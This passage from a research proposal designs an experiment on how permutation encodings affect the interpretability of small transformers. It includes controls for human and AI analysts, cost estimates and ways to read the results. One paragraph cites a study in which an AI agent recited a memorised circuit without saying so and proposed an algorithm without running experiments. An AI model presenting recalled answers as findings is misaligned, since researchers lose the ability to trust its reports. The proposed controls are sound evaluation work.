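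People learn from each network they study, so the order has to vary between analysts. AI agents can start afresh every time, which makes them useful for analyzing all 480 networks, but they may have memorized the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite a well-known circuit from memory, including the attention head numbers, but never mentioned this while analyzing the circuit. For another circuit, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments.

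Guessing is a serious problem because anyone who hears "length" and "reduced word" will suggest counting letters. Some analysts should write an account from the task and encoding alone, without access to the network, and the others should be scored on how much better they do. Some agents should also be given randomly shuffled experimental results. If their accounts are just as good, they aren't using the evidence. The shuffling has to be thorough, since Haklay and colleagues saw a clear decline only when more than 70 percent of the mixture was shuffled. They also found that results varied considerably between runs, so each network needs several runs.

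The experimenter should also use a fixed procedure to measure circuit size. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the input data or settings can produce very different circuits, so the experimenter should repeat each search on several samples of permutations and report the spread. Mueller and colleagues suggest measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

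The people grading the accounts should not know who wrote them or what the study is about. Khan and colleagues hid the agents' identities from their human judges. When two judges disagreed, the researchers kept the lower score because they considered it worse to credit a false explanation than to undervalue an incomplete one. Language models can do some of the grading, but *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, found larger differences between systems when human experts graded them. The paper attributes this to experts noticing subtler errors of method.

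Graders also need to rerun the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, and found at least one reproducibility problem in over 90 percent of them. The paper's checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts noticed, and 51 more that they missed. When the agent couldn't run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80 percent to about 45 percent.

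### Measuring the analysts' own mistakes

The experimenter should plant known algorithms in some of the networks, using the methods described earlier. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. The experimenter can test this by including some networks with an algorithm that isn't on the registered list and some trained on the scrambled encoding. If analysts report a listed algorithm for any of these, their expectations are influencing what they report.

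The most useful planted networks run the same algorithm on different encodings. One network could count inversions in a list, while another converts cycles to a list and then counts the inversions. Suppose analysts recover the counting step in 90 percent of the planted list networks and 60 percent of the planted cycle networks. If they succeed on 80 percent of the ordinary list networks and 55 percent of the ordinary cycle networks, the 25-point gap may reflect the analysts' difficulties with cycles rather than anything the networks learned.

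Unfamiliar notation could cause such difficulties. Most mathematicians have read far more lists than Lehmer codes, and the same is probably true of language models. The experimenter can measure this effect directly using the lists with renamed digits, because renaming doesn't change the distribution of trained networks. If analysts without the key to the new names take longer to understand these networks than those trained on ordinary lists, the extra time comes from the notation alone. The experimenter could also time analysts as they solve each task with pencil and paper.

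### An easier task or a more readable network?

A network that finds lengths from Lehmer codes will almost certainly be easier to explain than one that finds them from lists, because the conversion program has already made the 28 comparisons and the network only has to add eight digits. The whole calculation, including the conversion, is no simpler.

The experimenter should publish two scores for each encoding, one for the network alone and one for the network together with the shortest known conversion program. The second score depends on the form the data start in. If permutations arrive as Lehmer codes, a network that takes Lehmer codes needs no conversion program, but a network that takes lists does. Reporting the second score for two starting forms, such as lists and cycles, would show whether a conclusion depends on this choice.

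A network can also convert cycles into lists internally. To measure this, the experimenter can train one network to do the conversion and pass its output to a second network trained on lists. Analysts explain both networks, then explain a third trained directly on cycles. If the third network's explanation is shorter than the other two combined, that network has probably found a method that avoids the list. This seems likely for parity, because counting the cycles is simpler than rebuilding the list and comparing 28 pairs. There is no obvious way to avoid the list when computing length.

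### What the results could mean

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| One encoding scores best on all three tasks | A general property of the encoding helps, such as digits that don't constrain one another |
| The best encoding changes with the task | The fit between encoding and task matters |
| The advantage disappears when the score includes the conversion program | The encoding moved work out of the network |
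| The algorithms differ but the scores are similar | The encoding affects what networks learn but not how easily people can explain it |
| The algorithm is the same but the scores differ | The encoding affects how the network stores information, or analysts know one notation better |
| Networks with the same encoding differ as much as those with different encodings | Random starts matter more than the encoding |
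| Analysts rarely find a faithful account for any encoding | The networks are too hard for these analysts, and the question stays open |

The networks might also convert every encoding into the same internal form in their first layers and then do the same computation. High similarity scores wouldn't be enough to show this, because all the networks end up with the same answers. A stronger test is to fit a linear map from the middle layers of a cycle network to those of a list network, matching the activations for each item, and then run the rest of the list network on the converted activations from new permutations.

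Correct answers alone could mean that the cycle network had already finished the calculation. The analyst should therefore transplant one intermediate result at a time, such as the first digit of the Lehmer code, and check that the answer changes by the predicted amount. The same procedure should fail on an untrained network.

If the transplants succeed, an explanation of the later layers will hold for every encoding, and analysts can study those layers in whichever encoding they find easiest. Any difference in interpretability would then come from the conversion layers. Success is more plausible for the longest increasing subsequence than for parity, because a network can compute parity by counting loops, without using the list.

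### Cost and wider relevance

Computing is the less demanding part. The test needs 1,120 training runs: 480 for the main networks, 280 for the three control encodings, 120 for the second architecture and 240 for tuning. At half an hour each, which is a guess for networks of this size, the runs would take just over three weeks on one graphics processor.

Human analysis would cost much more. Suppose two analysts examine each network in the main comparison alone, which has 20 list networks, 20 cycle networks and eight networks with known answers. If each analyst spends a day per network, about what Gao and colleagues needed for each of their sparse circuits, the analysis would take 96 days. Checking the analysts' accounts would take about another 26 days, at the 2.2 hours per project that Bai and colleagues report for human evaluators. Agents could cover the remaining tasks and encodings, and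 the networks with known answers could be used to measure how reliable the agents are.

A smaller first stage would use only parity, with lists, cycles and the scrambled encoding. If agents and a few people found no difference between lists and cycles, the experimenter would have less reason to run the full design. But this stage would mainly test whether analysts can explain these networks at all.

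Results on permutations of eight items may not carry over to larger systems. A language model is trained on many encodings and can learn to translate between them, and pretraining on several encodings narrowed some of the accuracy gaps in Kvinge's experiments. Generalizing even to other small transformers calls for caution, because small changes in architecture changed how the networks counted in experiments by Behrens and colleagues.

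Repeating the experiment with a different kind of object would probably be more informative than moving to permutations of nine or ten items. The single Collatz step from the previous section would be a good choice. If base 6 made networks easier to explain for 3*n* + 1 but not for 5*n* + 1, the fit between encoding and task would matter for numbers as well as permutations.
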